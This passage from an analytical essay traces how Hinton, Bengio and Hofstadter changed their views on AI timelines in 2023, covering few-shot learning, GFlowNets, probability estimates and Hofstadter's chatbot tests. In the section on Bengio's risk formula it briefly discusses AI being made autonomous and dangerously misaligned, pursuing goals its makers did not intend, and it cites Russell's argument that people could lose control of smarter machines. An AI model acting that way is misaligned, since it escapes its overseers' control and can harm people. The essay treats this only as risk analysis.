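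These numbers are impressions, because nobody had measured how much GPT-4 or a person knew. By the autumn Hinton was saying 10,000 times. He was also counting the kind of knowledge that people write down, but much of what a brain holds is of other kinds, such as how to catch a ball or recognise a friend by her walk. Nobody knows how many of the brain's 100 trillion connections are available for storing facts. Still, GPT-4 could answer questions on far more subjects than any person could, so it probably had more general knowledge even if Hinton's numbers were far off.

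Hinton told the interviewer that by a "better" algorithm he meant one that could pack more information into a few connections. But brains may never have needed to do that. A person who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience, which means the brain has 40,000 connections for every second. A language model, by contrast, has to fit an enormous amount of text into relatively few connections. A learning method that suits one situation may do badly in the other, so backpropagation could be much better at compressing large amounts of text while the brain remains better at learning from limited experience.

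### People learn from less data

Critics of neural networks had long pointed out that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one or two pictures, while the networks of the 2010s needed large numbers of labelled examples. If brains learn much more from each example, models may know more than people only because they have read more, and Hinton's claim that models learn better would be wrong.

At the MIT panel, he replied that people had been unfairly comparing an MIT undergraduate, who had 20 years of learning, with a network that started with random weights. He argued that people learn quickly because they already know a lot, and that a machine can know a lot too. A fairer comparison would use a large language model that had already been trained, and he thought that on a new task "there's not nearly so much difference" between it and the student. The model can often pick up the task from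 a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning. For example, if the prompt shows that in an invented language one *mun* becomes two *munik* and one *tarp* becomes two *tarpik*, the model can give the plural of *sel* as *selik* without any change to its weights.

This is a good answer to the claim that neural networks can't learn quickly. It doesn't show that they are as efficient as people overall, because it leaves out how much data the earlier learning took. Someone who hears or reads 50,000 words a day takes in about 365 million by the age of 20. A large model in 2023 might have trained on a trillion or more, about 3,000 times as many.

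Evolution may have done the earlier learning for people. But the human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or six billion bits. That is less than a two-thousandth of the 16 trillion bits in the model's weights, so people cannot be born with anything like a model's stock of facts. They may be born with a very good way of learning, which would count against Hinton. On the other hand, children get far more data than the word count suggests, because they see, hear and touch things all day.

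In Rothman's profile, which Scanlan reproduces in full, LeCun raises the same difficulty about physical skills. He points out that any teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours with hardly any supervision, while the self-driving cars of 2023 needed hundreds of engineers and detailed maps of whole cities. By Hinton's reasoning, the teenager also starts with at least 16 years of practice at seeing and moving. Language models had no such practice, and in 2023 it was uncertain how they would get it.

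### The joke and other tests

Hinton's argument about hardware might have mattered less if the models had not also begun to do things he hadn't expected. According to a report carried by KUNC, he was unsettled when a chatbot he was testing at Google seemed to understand a joke he told it. Journalists repeated this example more often than any other. The chatbot was probably a version of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time. When Google announced PaLM in April 2022, it advertised explaining jokes among the model's abilities.

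To explain a joke, a system usually has to supply something the teller left out and say why it is funny, which is hard to do by matching words. Hinton later tried a joke of his own on ChatGPT. Fox News had asked him for an interview, and he had thought of replying "Fox News is an oxy moron". ChatGPT said the sentence implied that Fox News was fake news. It added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin, only after he pointed out the space before "moron". Rothman writes that Hinton was astonished.

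He also gave GPT-4 a puzzle about painting a house. Some of the rooms are white, some are blue and some are yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised painting the blue rooms yellow. Most people would paint them white, but GPT-4's answer also works because all the yellow rooms will fade to white in time. The solution requires keeping track of how the colours will change, a sort of common sense that was very difficult for older AI programs. Hinton put GPT-4's reasoning at the level of a person with an IQ of 80 or 90.

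Hinton also asked GPT-4 what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb. It first described the very different scales on which they release energy, and then identified both as chain reactions. In a compost heap, warmth makes the microbes work faster, which produces more warmth. In a bomb, each atom that splits can set off others. Hinton said that most people see nothing in common between the two. Like Hofstadter, he considered analogy central to thought, and he expected a system with thousands of times more knowledge than a person to find analogies that people would miss.

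None of these tests was a proper experiment. Hinton chose the questions and told audiences about the successes, so there is no way to know how often the models failed. At the MIT panel, his former student Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, said that when a model solves a hard problem, it may have reasoned, or its training data may have included something similar. He added that people post impressive examples online, but when others try something similar, the model fails. Hinton took some precautions by experimenting on GPT-4 before it could search the web and trying varied questions in fresh sessions.

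His own record is better evidence that something had changed. In 2018 he thought there was only a very small chance that a machine would hold its own in a two-hour conversation before the end of the 2020s. Toronto Life reports that by 2023 it seemed to him that machines were passing the Turing test. He may have had an easier version of the test in mind, but he had underestimated how quickly machines would learn to converse.

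*‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) quotes Hinton as telling the BBC that GPT-4 was far ahead of any person in general knowledge but "not as good" at reasoning. As far as he could tell, chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but he worried about how fast they were improving.

### Whether prediction requires understanding

Many critics thought such examples proved little because they saw a language model as "glorified autocomplete" that only recombines text people have written. Hinton accepted the description but denied that it was an insult. To be really good at predicting the next word, he told Rothman, "you have to understand what's being said". He argued that training a network to predict well therefore forces it to understand. He added that people do something similar when they write, since a word comes to mind because it fits and the writer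 can't say exactly why.

Hinton went too far in saying that understanding is the only way to predict well. Training rewards whatever lowers the error, and memorised phrases or crude rules of thumb can lower it a lot. They work less well on sums that never appeared in the training text. A network that keeps getting those right must have learned some arithmetic, but it may understand little about other subjects. Finding out how much a model understands therefore requires testing it on new problems in each subject.

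At the May conference, an audience member raised another version of the objection, that the models' words had no connection to real things. Hinton found it "very hard to believe that they don't have semantics" when they could solve the painting puzzle. He agreed that a model trained only on text was not grounded in the world the way a robot would be. But Google had already connected language models to robots, which could close a drawer when asked.

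He also complained that critics had changed their standard. In the early 1970s, a program by Terry Winograd moved blocks around in a simulated world. If it put the red block in the green box when told to, researchers were willing to say it had understood. Now that neural networks could do this, people said it wasn't enough. Hofstadter had done much the same after Deep Blue won at chess. But it can be reasonable to change a test after seeing how a machine passes it. Winograd's program couldn't do anything outside its world of blocks, which is a good reason to think the old standard was too low.

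### What the argument implies about dates

Even if Hinton was right, his argument mainly concerns how capable digital systems can eventually become, and it gives very little evidence about when. Computers had been able to run identical copies of a program for decades, and he had helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986. If those facts showed that superhuman AI was near, they would have shown it just as well in 1990.

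Hinton's argument shortened his timeline by removing a reason to expect delay. As long as he believed that AI needed the brain's method of learning, he had to allow time for someone to discover it. Suppose, using invented figures, that he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years if it needed such a discovery and 70% if it did not. If he was 80% sure that it needed one, his overall estimate would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70%, or 22%. If the analogue project then lowered that 80% to 20%, his estimate would rise to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 70%, or 58%. His timeline would be much shorter, although he had learned nothing new about how fast the technology was moving.

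The 70% in this example would have to come from somewhere else, such as trends in computing power. Hinton told Rothman that if someone had started a program on a fast research computer in 1985 and left it running until 2023, the best AI systems of 2023 could have caught up in under a second. That helps to explain why methods from the 1980s had suddenly begun to work so well, but it doesn't show how much more computing power human-level AI would need.

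*Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2023 TIME profile, suggested that AI systems might have 100 trillion connections, about as many as the human brain, in less than five years. But if models can store far more than a person in a hundredth of the connections, as Hinton argued, there is no particular reason to expect them to match people when the numbers are equal. They might do so much earlier, or they might need something that extra connections do not provide.

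He also told the Guardian that models which had read everything on the web might not get much further without access to people's private data. At the May conference he called this possible limit "a ray of hope", though he expected video to provide plenty of new material. In the Guardian interview he also said that he had "huge uncertainty" and that people who were confident were "crazy". His wide range of dates fits that uncertainty, and he kept adjusting it in later years.

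Hinton said the models still lacked reasoning. An audience member had asked how a system that learned from human text could ever perform thought experiments, as Einstein had. Hinton compared chatbots to AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero has one part that suggests promising moves and another that judges positions, and it searches ahead through long sequences of moves and replies. He said that without the search it would still play fairly well by intuition, and that chatbots had reached that stage. "But that will come," he said of the missing reasoning, and he expected it to make them much smarter. He thought developers would add it by training models to make their beliefs consistent with one another. Developers did add such reasoning from 2024, though mainly by rewarding correct answers, and the models improved greatly.

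## Bengio's revision in 2023: the gap in reasoning ability narrows

Hinton expected developers to add reasoning soon. Bengio saw its absence as the main reason to think human-level AI was far away, and he had spent years trying to develop it. He shortened his timeline in 2023 because language models had begun to reason better than he expected without any new idea, and because he thought his own laboratory might have the idea the models still needed.

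### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

Early in 2022, Bengio wrote in a blog post called *Superintelligence* that there was "no scientific basis" for predicting the pace of AI, and he compared naming an exact date to the prophecies of Nostradamus. Research could stall on one problem for a long time or speed up after a breakthrough. About 18 months later, he published a range of dates with a confidence level.

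In his August 2023 essay, Bengio recalled that when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. He found cases where its output was incoherent and took them as a sign that it was still a long way from system 2, or deliberate, reasoning. His writing from the time is consistent with this recollection. In late December 2022, he wrote in *Yoshua Bengio Wants Neural Nets That Reason* that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap" between AI and people. He pointed out that a network needed a huge amount of play to learn a video game that a person picks up quickly, and that networks were often confident when they were wrong.

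Within a month or two of the release, he had grown much more impressed. The first surprise was that AI had mastered language, which he had expected to take at least ten years, and perhaps several decades, he told ACM ByteCast (2024). He knew about scaling laws but had not foreseen that better next-word prediction would produce fluent conversation, and in 2024 he still thought nobody understood why it had.

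He was also struck by how general the models were. Earlier systems could do only the tasks developers had trained them on, perhaps five or ten. Now a user could explain a new task in words, give a few examples, and often get a reasonable attempt. He called this a "regime change" that autumn in an Obsolete interview, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*.

According to the August essay, ChatGPT could in most cases produce "the appearance of reasoning", and progress on system 2 was apparent with GPT-4 in March 2023. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power and trained for longer, or on more or better data. He was guessing, since OpenAI had not disclosed how it built GPT-4. If he was right, scaling had improved an ability that he had argued in his papers needed new ingredients.

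Bengio did not give up that argument at once. A week after GPT-4's release, he and his doctoral student Edward Hu wrote in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that further scaling was "unlikely to resolve" the models' factual errors and unpredictable behaviour. They cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that had turned up many tasks on which larger models did worse, many of them involving reasoning. In April, he described a small experiment of his own in Eye on AI's *Yoshua Bengio Weighs in on the Pause and Building a World Model*. ChatGPT could add and multiply one-digit numbers very well, but it usually failed with three digits, even when he told it to work step by step.

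The August essay makes Bengio's change of mind look simpler than it was, because he never decided that scaling alone would be enough. In June, his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* conceded that fundamental pieces were missing, but suggested that "minor algorithmic changes" might fill the rest of the gap within a few years. Bengio already had a candidate for such a change.

### Generative flow networks

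The candidate was the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a way of training neural networks. Bengio's son Emmanuel led the first paper on it, which dates from 2021 according to Mila's *GFlowNets*. In his 2022 post *Generative Flow Networks*, Bengio wrote that he had "rarely been as enthusiastic about a new research direction".

Bengio and Hu divide reasoning into a "world model", which holds knowledge, and an "inference machine", which uses that knowledge to find answers. In the board game Go, the world model is tiny because the game has few rules, but finding a good move is so hard that it takes a very large network. A language model uses a single network for both jobs, which Bengio and Hu considered its "Achilles' heel". It has no separate store of knowledge against which to check what it is about to write.

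Bengio gave Eye on AI the example of a mathematical proof. The inference machine proposes a sequence of steps, and the world model checks that each step follows from known facts. If the inference machine makes something up, it gets a very low reward, so over time it learns to be coherent.

Standard reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as possible, could also do this, but it tends to settle on one high-scoring answer and ignore the rest. A GFlowNet learns to give each answer x with a probability proportional to its reward R(x):

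P(x) = R(x) / (the sum of the rewards of all possible answers).

Suppose a lawn is wet, and the world model scores three explanations by how well they fit, giving 6 to rain, 3 to a sprinkler and 1 to a burst pipe. A system that maximises reward learns to answer "rain" every time, whereas a GFlowNet learns to answer "rain" 60% of the time, "sprinkler" 30% and "burst pipe" 10%.

Dividing each answer's reward by the total is easy with three answers, but a chain of 20 steps with ten options at each step has 10²⁰ possible versions, too many to list and add up. A GFlowNet therefore builds its answer one step at a time and learns how much reward lies in each direction. Bengio compares this to water flowing through branching channels. In the lawn example, the first step might be to decide whether the water came from above or from the ground. Six units of reward flow towards "above" and four towards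 "ground", where the four units split into three for the sprinkler and one for the pipe. The network chooses "ground" with probability 4/10 and then "sprinkler" with probability 3/4, which gives the correct 30%.

The network's first estimates of the flows are arbitrary. Training adjusts them until the flow into every junction equals the flow out, and the flow that reaches each answer equals that answer's reward. The network then produces every answer with the right probability, without anyone having added up all the rewards.

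Bengio saw two advantages for reasoning. First, the network keeps several possible explanations, so it can detect when it should be uncertain. If two theories fit the facts equally well but predict different outcomes, a sensible system acts cautiously. Second, the world model can grade any number of practice questions, so developers could make the inference machine very large without running out of real data to train it on.

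Bengio could imagine the gap closing soon because the method was meant to complement scaling, and companies already had enormous networks and the money to train them. In his FAQ, the "working hypothesis" was that superhuman AI could be built by training existing designs towards different objectives, so that they would reason better and imagine plans. If that was correct, it would not require a new kind of machine.

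The evidence that GFlowNets would do this for language models was thin in August 2023. They had helped to design molecules and to identify which variables in a dataset cause others, mostly on fairly small problems. Two months later, *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a language model's "chain of thought", the intermediate steps it writes before an answer. The paper treated the chain as a missing link between a question and its answer. In one example, a story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and a good link is "She ate a mouse". The reward for a link is the probability that the original language model gives to the whole sequence, so a link that makes the story more natural gets a higher reward.

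The experiments used a model with six billion weights. Hu and colleagues report that on arithmetic with a calculation tool, with only 50 demonstrations to learn from, their method, GFlowNet training, did 63% better than either ordinary training on examples or a standard form of reinforcement learning. In a simpler test, they asked a model for random whole numbers up to 100. After standard reinforcement learning, the model gave valid numbers but still strongly favoured some of them, while GFlowNet training made its choices almost perfectly even. These results show that the method can work on a language model, but they provide little evidence about whether it would help a model the size of GPT-4 with difficult problems.

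Bengio was right that a change in training could greatly improve reasoning in networks of the existing kind, but so far he has been wrong about which change. Models from 2024 reason better mainly because they were trained with rewards for correct answers, a method closer to the reinforcement learning he had hoped to improve on.

### What the 5-to-20-year interval implies

Bengio's interval of 5 to 20 years, given with 90% confidence, does not specify a median. Estimating one requires assumptions about how the probability is distributed, so the figures that follow are a reconstruction and not his own forecast.

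Suppose Bengio gave human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving before August 2028 and a 5% chance of arriving after August 2043, and that the waiting time is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median wait is then √(5 × 20), or 10 years, which points to August 2033. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(20/10) / 1.645, or about 0.42. The start of 2030 was 6.4 years away, and ln(6.4/10) / 0.42 is about −1.06. Roughly 14% of a bell curve lies below that point, so he would have given human-level AI about a one-in-seven chance of arriving before 2030.

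Other assumptions fit his words equally well:

| Assumed shape | Median | Chance by the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 5% on each side | August 2033 | 14% |
| Ordinary bell curve, 5% on each side | Early 2036 | 9% |
| Lognormal, 2% earlier and 8% later | About the start of 2035 | 7% |
| No chance for 4.7 years, then the same chance each year until it arrives | Late 2031 | 28% |

His interval is compatible with medians that differ by about four years and with chances of arrival before 2030 that differ by a factor of four. It could fit anything from a strong expectation of arrival in the early 2030s to a mild expectation of arrival in the mid-2030s.

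Bengio gave two different confidence levels for his range of 5 to 20 years, and they are easy to confuse. The "95% confidence interval" in his FAQ of June 2023 is for superhuman intelligence, not for the human-level AI of his August forecast. Applying 95% to the August forecast would make little difference. The lognormal median would stay at 10 years, and the chance of human-level AI by the start of 2030 would fall to about 10%. Giving the same range for both targets is consistent with Hinton's argument, which Bengio had accepted, that digital hardware would make any machine built on the principles of human intelligence superhuman almost automatically.

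His account of his old estimate varies more. It was "decades to centuries" in August, 20 to 100 years in the FAQ, and a few decades to a century in his Senate testimony. The FAQ's lower bound of 20 years became the upper bound of his new estimate. Treating 20 to 100 years as a lognormal interval too gives a median of √(20 × 100), or about 45 years, so his expected wait shrank by more than three-quarters.

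He made a five-year timeline sound much more likely than one in twenty when he told Obsolete, "It may come in five years, maybe more if we're lucky." The ends of the interval are round numbers, so their exact values don't mean much.

### Whether the remaining gap was small

Bengio supposed that GPT-4 was a bigger model of much the same design as its predecessors. If so, it was a natural test of whether language models reasoned badly only because they were too small. GPT-4 reasoned better, which was evidence against his old view, and he was right to revise it.

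But it was evidence about how fast the models were improving, and the date also depends on how far they had to go. In his FAQ, an imagined sceptic raises this objection, saying that researchers often reach the top of a mountain only to see another behind it. "Very true," Bengio replied, adding that there might or might not be a major obstacle that nobody could yet see. By the time of a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the best models had become much better at reasoning, but another obstacle had appeared. Bengio said they were furthest behind people in planning, especially over long tasks.

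It was hard to judge how close models were to reasoning reliably because small error rates compound over long arguments. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects its mistakes. It will complete a 10-step argument correctly about 60% of the time, but a 50-step argument only 8% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will complete the 50-step argument about 60% of the time. Someone who saw only the earlier failures on long problems would therefore think the model was much further from success than it was, while someone who saw only short problems would think it was nearly there.

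Critics objected, more basically, that a program can appear to reason without reasoning. Mind Matters (2023) quotes a paper by Philip Johnson-Laird and Marco Ragni, who study human reasoning and hold that chatbots pass the Turing test but do not think. They proposed treating a program like a participant in a psychology study. An examiner would test its inferences, then whether it understands its own way of reasoning, and finally inspect its source code if possible. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, calls the Turing test a measure of human gullibility. He recalls Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose success in 2014 was supposed to be a milestone but led nowhere.

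Marcus's point mainly weakens the part of Bengio's case based on fluent conversation, which had impressed Bengio so much. Researchers can check whether a system only imitates reasoning, because such a system should fail on unfamiliar problems. Multiplying three-digit numbers is a reasonable small test, since there are 810,000 ordered pairs, too many for a model to have seen every product in ordinary text. ChatGPT failed this test in early 2023, which supported the critics at the time.

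Johnson-Laird and Ragni asked whether a program reasons the way people do. Bengio had defined human-level AI by performance on cognitive tasks, so a machine could meet his definition without reasoning that way. Whether it was really thinking mattered to his timeline only if imitating thought would not be enough to reach human performance.

### The case for acting on a modest chance

Bengio also argued that people who doubted the short timeline should prepare for it anyway. He borrowed an example from Leo Szilard, the physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of one happening at about 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio concluded that scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but that decision-makers have to act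 while they are still uncertain.

His FAQ turns this into a formula for the risk of catastrophe:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

Bengio invited experts to put their own probabilities on four claims. A is that within 10 years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that someone then deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and C is that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, so that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. D is that existing defences protect humanity anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has a probability of 10%, B and C 50% each, and D 80%. If B and C are independent, the chance of at least one is 75%, and the overall risk is 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 1.5%, a chance of catastrophe that few regulators would allow for a power station.

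This is a good argument for precaution if the other probabilities are roughly right, but it doesn't support Bengio's timeline, because it works almost as well for someone who gives superhuman AI a 10% chance within 10 years and expects it in 2070. Bengio acknowledged this in the FAQ, writing that even people who disagreed with his range of dates could hardly rule out that the gap might close in a few years.

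### His resistance to the conclusion

Bengio thought he had been slow to see the danger partly because he did not want to see it. David Krueger, whose master's degree he supervised, had worried about the risks of advanced AI for about a decade, and Bengio told Obsolete that he hadn't paid much attention. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of machines smarter than themselves. He wrote in August 2023 that he had understood the argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for his own career, and that he went on "somehow looking the other way".

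He explained this by the need to think well of oneself. He had built his identity on the belief that his work was good for humanity, and it is painful to consider that it might be destructive. A long timeline made that easier to avoid, because a danger decades or centuries away seemed to call for no change in what he did each day. He also mentioned a grandchild, then 20 months old, whom he could not put out of his mind once he took the risk seriously. (A BBC headline that May had him feeling "lost" over his life's work, which he denied ever saying.)

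Bengio mostly describes a reluctance to think about risk, and his technical reasons for expecting slow progress were sincere and fairly good. Still, that reluctance helps explain why he tested those reasons so little and why he responded to ChatGPT by looking for mistakes. He also gave this account soon after changing sides, and people who have recently done so may exaggerate how blind they used to be. He said that biases were probably still affecting his judgment.

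Bengio did not mention a bias that would push towards a short timeline. A researcher who has worked enthusiastically on a method for over two years is likely to overrate its chance of success, and Bengio's hopes for GFlowNets were part of his reason for expecting human-level AI so soon. Those hopes also put him in an awkward position, since success would bring closer the machines he now feared. By May 2023, he was proposing in *AI Scientists* to use the same line of research for AI that would suggest scientific theories but have no goals and take no actions in the world.

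## Hofstadter's revision in 2023: his tests, his surprise and his doubts

Bengio first responded to ChatGPT by looking for its mistakes. Hofstadter had already done this with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and in June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that he had found plenty. A year later, he said his beliefs about minds and machines were collapsing.

### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

In the Economist article *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he listed things that neural networks could now do, from translating idiomatic prose to predicting how proteins fold, and admitted that he had "never expected (or wished)" to see any of them in his lifetime. But he disagreed with people who thought conscious machines were close. He and a colleague, David Bender, had been asking GPT-3 nonsensical questions. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast,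 it replied that they "typically eat toast and fruit". It also said that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016.

Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought there were no concepts behind its answers, only a huge amount of absorbed text. He argued that most users missed this because they asked questions the text already answered. That month he was also arguing about GPT-3 by email with a group that included the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) lists Hofstadter among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

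Later that month, rictic, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, repeated the test in a post titled *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. This time the prompt told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense. Rictic flipped a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a sensible question or one of Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense questions, and GPT-3 reliably distinguished the two.

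GPT-3 continues a text, so after a series of questions with confident answers, the most likely continuation is another confident answer, however silly the question. Rictic also pointed out that one of the original questions, about the record for walking across the English Channel, wasn't entirely nonsense, because a Sudanese refugee nearly did it in 2015 through the Channel Tunnel.

Davis (2022), a computer scientist who had been in the same email debate, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Some comments under rictic's post support this. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when one commenter asked how large a house the American writer Lysander Spooner grew up in and when another gave it a long multiplication. Both questions are unusual but sensible. When the first commenter also allowed "don't know" as an answer, GPT-3 gave that answer to the question about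 Spooner's house.

Another commenter objected that the new prompt made the test much easier. Suppose, using the commenter's rough figures, that GPT-3 normally assigns a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense (odds of 1 to 9,999), and that the prompt raises this to 1 in 3 (odds of 1 to 2). Reaching 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000 without the prompt but only by 8 with it. A crude clue, such as "Obama" appearing near "prime number", might be enough for a factor of 8, while a factor of 40,000 would probably take some understanding of the question.

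This is a good objection to the retest, but it soon mattered much less. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months after Hofstadter's article, and according to a later comment on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, it got the questions right with no special prompt. OpenAI had trained it further on human ratings, so it may have learned to challenge odd questions without understanding much more about eggs or bridges, and it still made things up. But Hofstadter had treated the failures on these questions as a sign that there was nothing behind the text, and they disappeared without a fundamentally different type of machine. As with Google Translate in 2018, he had found a real weakness, but this was little evidence of how long it would last.

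Hofstadter also estimated in the article that a machine that knew itself as well as a person does was "at least decades away", though he asked readers not to hold him to this. He was talking about consciousness, and he thought a machine might learn to recognise absurd questions well before it became conscious. The estimate is therefore a poor baseline for his 2023 remarks about machines becoming more intelligent than people.

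### The interview with Amy Jo Kim

Kim posted her interview with Hofstadter on 29 June 2023. Her partner, Scott Kim, had been friends with him since 1975, when Hofstadter was writing *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter spoke much more openly in the interview than he did in print. He said it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing".

He had learned to program as a teenager, around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. He saw artificial intelligence as the art of making very rigid machines behave fluidly, and that goal seemed so remote that he never worried about it. Then computers mastered chess and Go, got better and better at translation, and began to answer hard questions and write poetry. Now he thought the human race would soon be "eclipsed" by something as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He could imagine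 accepting this if it took hundreds of years, but it seemed to be happening in a few. He said, though, that the systems of 2023 still made too many mistakes for anyone to call them more intelligent than people.

He also explained to Kim why he had begun to take the chatbots' words seriously. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that built grammatical sentences out of random words. Some sounded fairly meaningful, and he wondered what his own sentences had that these lacked. He decided that symbols have meaning when they consistently track something in the world. The needle of a fuel gauge, for example, means something because it moves with the level in the tank.

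By this standard, he thought, the words of systems like ChatGPT had a good deal of meaning. If they had meaning, he reasoned, there were ideas behind them, and therefore thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down the systems were. A year after writing that there were no concepts behind GPT-3's answers, he told Kim it was "misleading" to dismiss everything such systems produced as meaningless.

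The first step of this argument is reasonable. A chatbot that learns from text gets its knowledge of the world second-hand, but a map copied from another map still shows where the streets are. The next step, from meaning to thought, is weaker, because a map can be accurate without having any ideas. To support it, Hofstadter needed evidence that the systems could use their symbols flexibly.

Two weeks later, he described some of his tests to David Brooks, a New York Times columnist who called him after hearing the interview. In Brooks's *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed* (2023), Hofstadter says that intelligence means finding the essence of a situation, which people do mostly by analogy. For example, if a columnist hears that you didn't read his column and says he never wanted you to, you think "sour grapes". Hofstadter said that AI could not reliably do this kind of thing two years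 earlier, but now did it all the time.

This was a much bigger concession than any he had made over chess. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he could decide that chess didn't require thought, but he couldn't say that about analogy because he believed thought mostly consisted of it. But he gave Brooks only an impression, without test results. He and Mitchell had invented letter puzzles for studying analogy, and testing with new ones would have provided better evidence.

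Hofstadter was more guarded about consciousness in his comments to Brooks than the headline suggested. He thought people were "approaching the stage" where they would have to grant such machines "some degree of consciousness". He believed that consciousness comes in degrees, and that a bee has a little, a dog more, an infant more still and an adult the most. Brooks replied that chatbots were only piggybacking on thoughts that people had already put into words. Brooks still believed this after their conversation, but wrote that he did so a lot less fervently than he had the week before.

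### Signals that run one way

Hofstadter told Kim that large language models had "completely surprised" him, because signals in them travel in only one direction and he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. He said it made no sense to him, and that this just showed he was naive.

His surprise came from his theory of the self. He thought an "I" was a "strange loop", a system that represents itself and is changed by what it finds. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had also distinguished programs that can repeat a step only a fixed number of times from programs that can repeat it as often as needed. Programs of the first kind can't solve some problems, and a one-way network looks like a program of that kind.

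Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, a stack of layers. Text goes in at the bottom, each layer passes its results up to the next, and the probabilities for the next word come out at the top. Nothing travels back down during this pass, so a model with 100 layers takes 100 steps per pass, however hard the question is.

But the program then adds the chosen word to the text and runs the network again. If f is one pass through the network and x₁, …, xₜ are the words so far, the program picks

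xₜ₊₁ from f(x₁, …, xₜ), and then xₜ₊₂ from f(x₁, …, xₜ, xₜ₊₁).

There is no loop inside f, but a program runs it in a loop, and each word the model writes affects everything it writes afterwards.

If a model is asked for 17 × 24 and answers at once, it has to do the whole calculation in a single pass. If it shows its working, it might start with "17 × 20 = 340". This becomes part of its input, so it can go on to "17 × 4 = 68" and then add the two results to get 408. If the working takes 30 symbols, a model with 100 layers has had up to 3,000 steps instead of 100. It is also a bad idea to ask such a model for a yes or no before its reasons, because it then has to choose the answer before it has written any of the reasoning.

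Several people who discussed the interview online thought this loop solved Hofstadter's puzzle. Others doubted that it could carry enough information. If a model chooses from about 65,000 words and word fragments, each choice conveys at most 16 bits, a tiny fraction of what the network has just computed. A third group replied that the model also stores its internal results for all the earlier words, which can amount to gigabytes.

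The stored results help because later passes can read them, but those passes can't revise them, and each layer's results feed only into the layers above it. Only the chosen word gets from the top of the stack back to the bottom, so the stored results don't complete the loop. This is a bit like thinking by writing notes and rereading them, which helps people too, although people also have many loops inside their heads.

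The loop explains how a one-way network can follow a long argument. The improvement in reasoning since 2024 supports this, because developers got much of it by training models to write out long chains of steps before answering. The loop does not explain why a single pass can do so much, such as finding the next word in a good explanation of a joke. It also isn't a strange loop in Hofstadter's sense, because he would not call something an "I" just for having feedback, as a thermostat does.

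Hofstadter may therefore have conceded more than he needed to. He could have kept believing that deep thinking requires loops, since the models have one. It was harder to keep believing that a thinking machine had to be about as intricate as a brain, because a transformer is much simpler. He told Kim that the human mind was perhaps less complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books. His earlier belief in the mind's complexity had been his main reason for expecting thinking machines to take hundreds of years.

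He offered no date or probability in its place, only loose figures when people asked what he meant by "soon". He also told Kim that he had seen an interview in which Hinton partly regretted his life's work and compared AI to the wheel in importance. Hofstadter's alarm was probably not entirely independent of Hinton's, so it adds less evidence than if he had reached it alone.

### GPT-4 writes as Hofstadter

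A week before the interview appeared, The Atlantic had published a very different piece by Hofstadter, *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University* (2023). He was horrified that Indiana University had encouraged its staff and students to try chatbots for drafting things like syllabuses and reviews, and he called chatbots "a grave menace to our entire culture and society". As far as he could tell, they had understood nothing they had ingested "in the way that an intelligent human being would". Friends had recently sent him two of ChatGPT's proofs of Fermat's last theorem, a famously difficult result, and both contained middle-school-level mistakes.

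He wrote a second essay for the magazine in July. A reader who wanted to tell the story of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* on a website had asked GPT-4 to write it in the first person as Hofstadter, and had sent him the result for approval. He calls the text "a travesty from top to bottom" in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). Mill's *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him as finding such models "repellent and threatening to humanity".

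Hofstadter told Kim that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* grew out of a 32-page letter to a friend, and that he called the first draft "Gödel's Theorem and the Human Brain". He added Bach later, after typing the word "fugue" above a dialogue for fun, and Escher because his father thought the book should have more pictures. GPT-4's account was that he noticed a common thread in the work of Gödel, Escher and Bach and built a book on it, which anyone might guess from the title.

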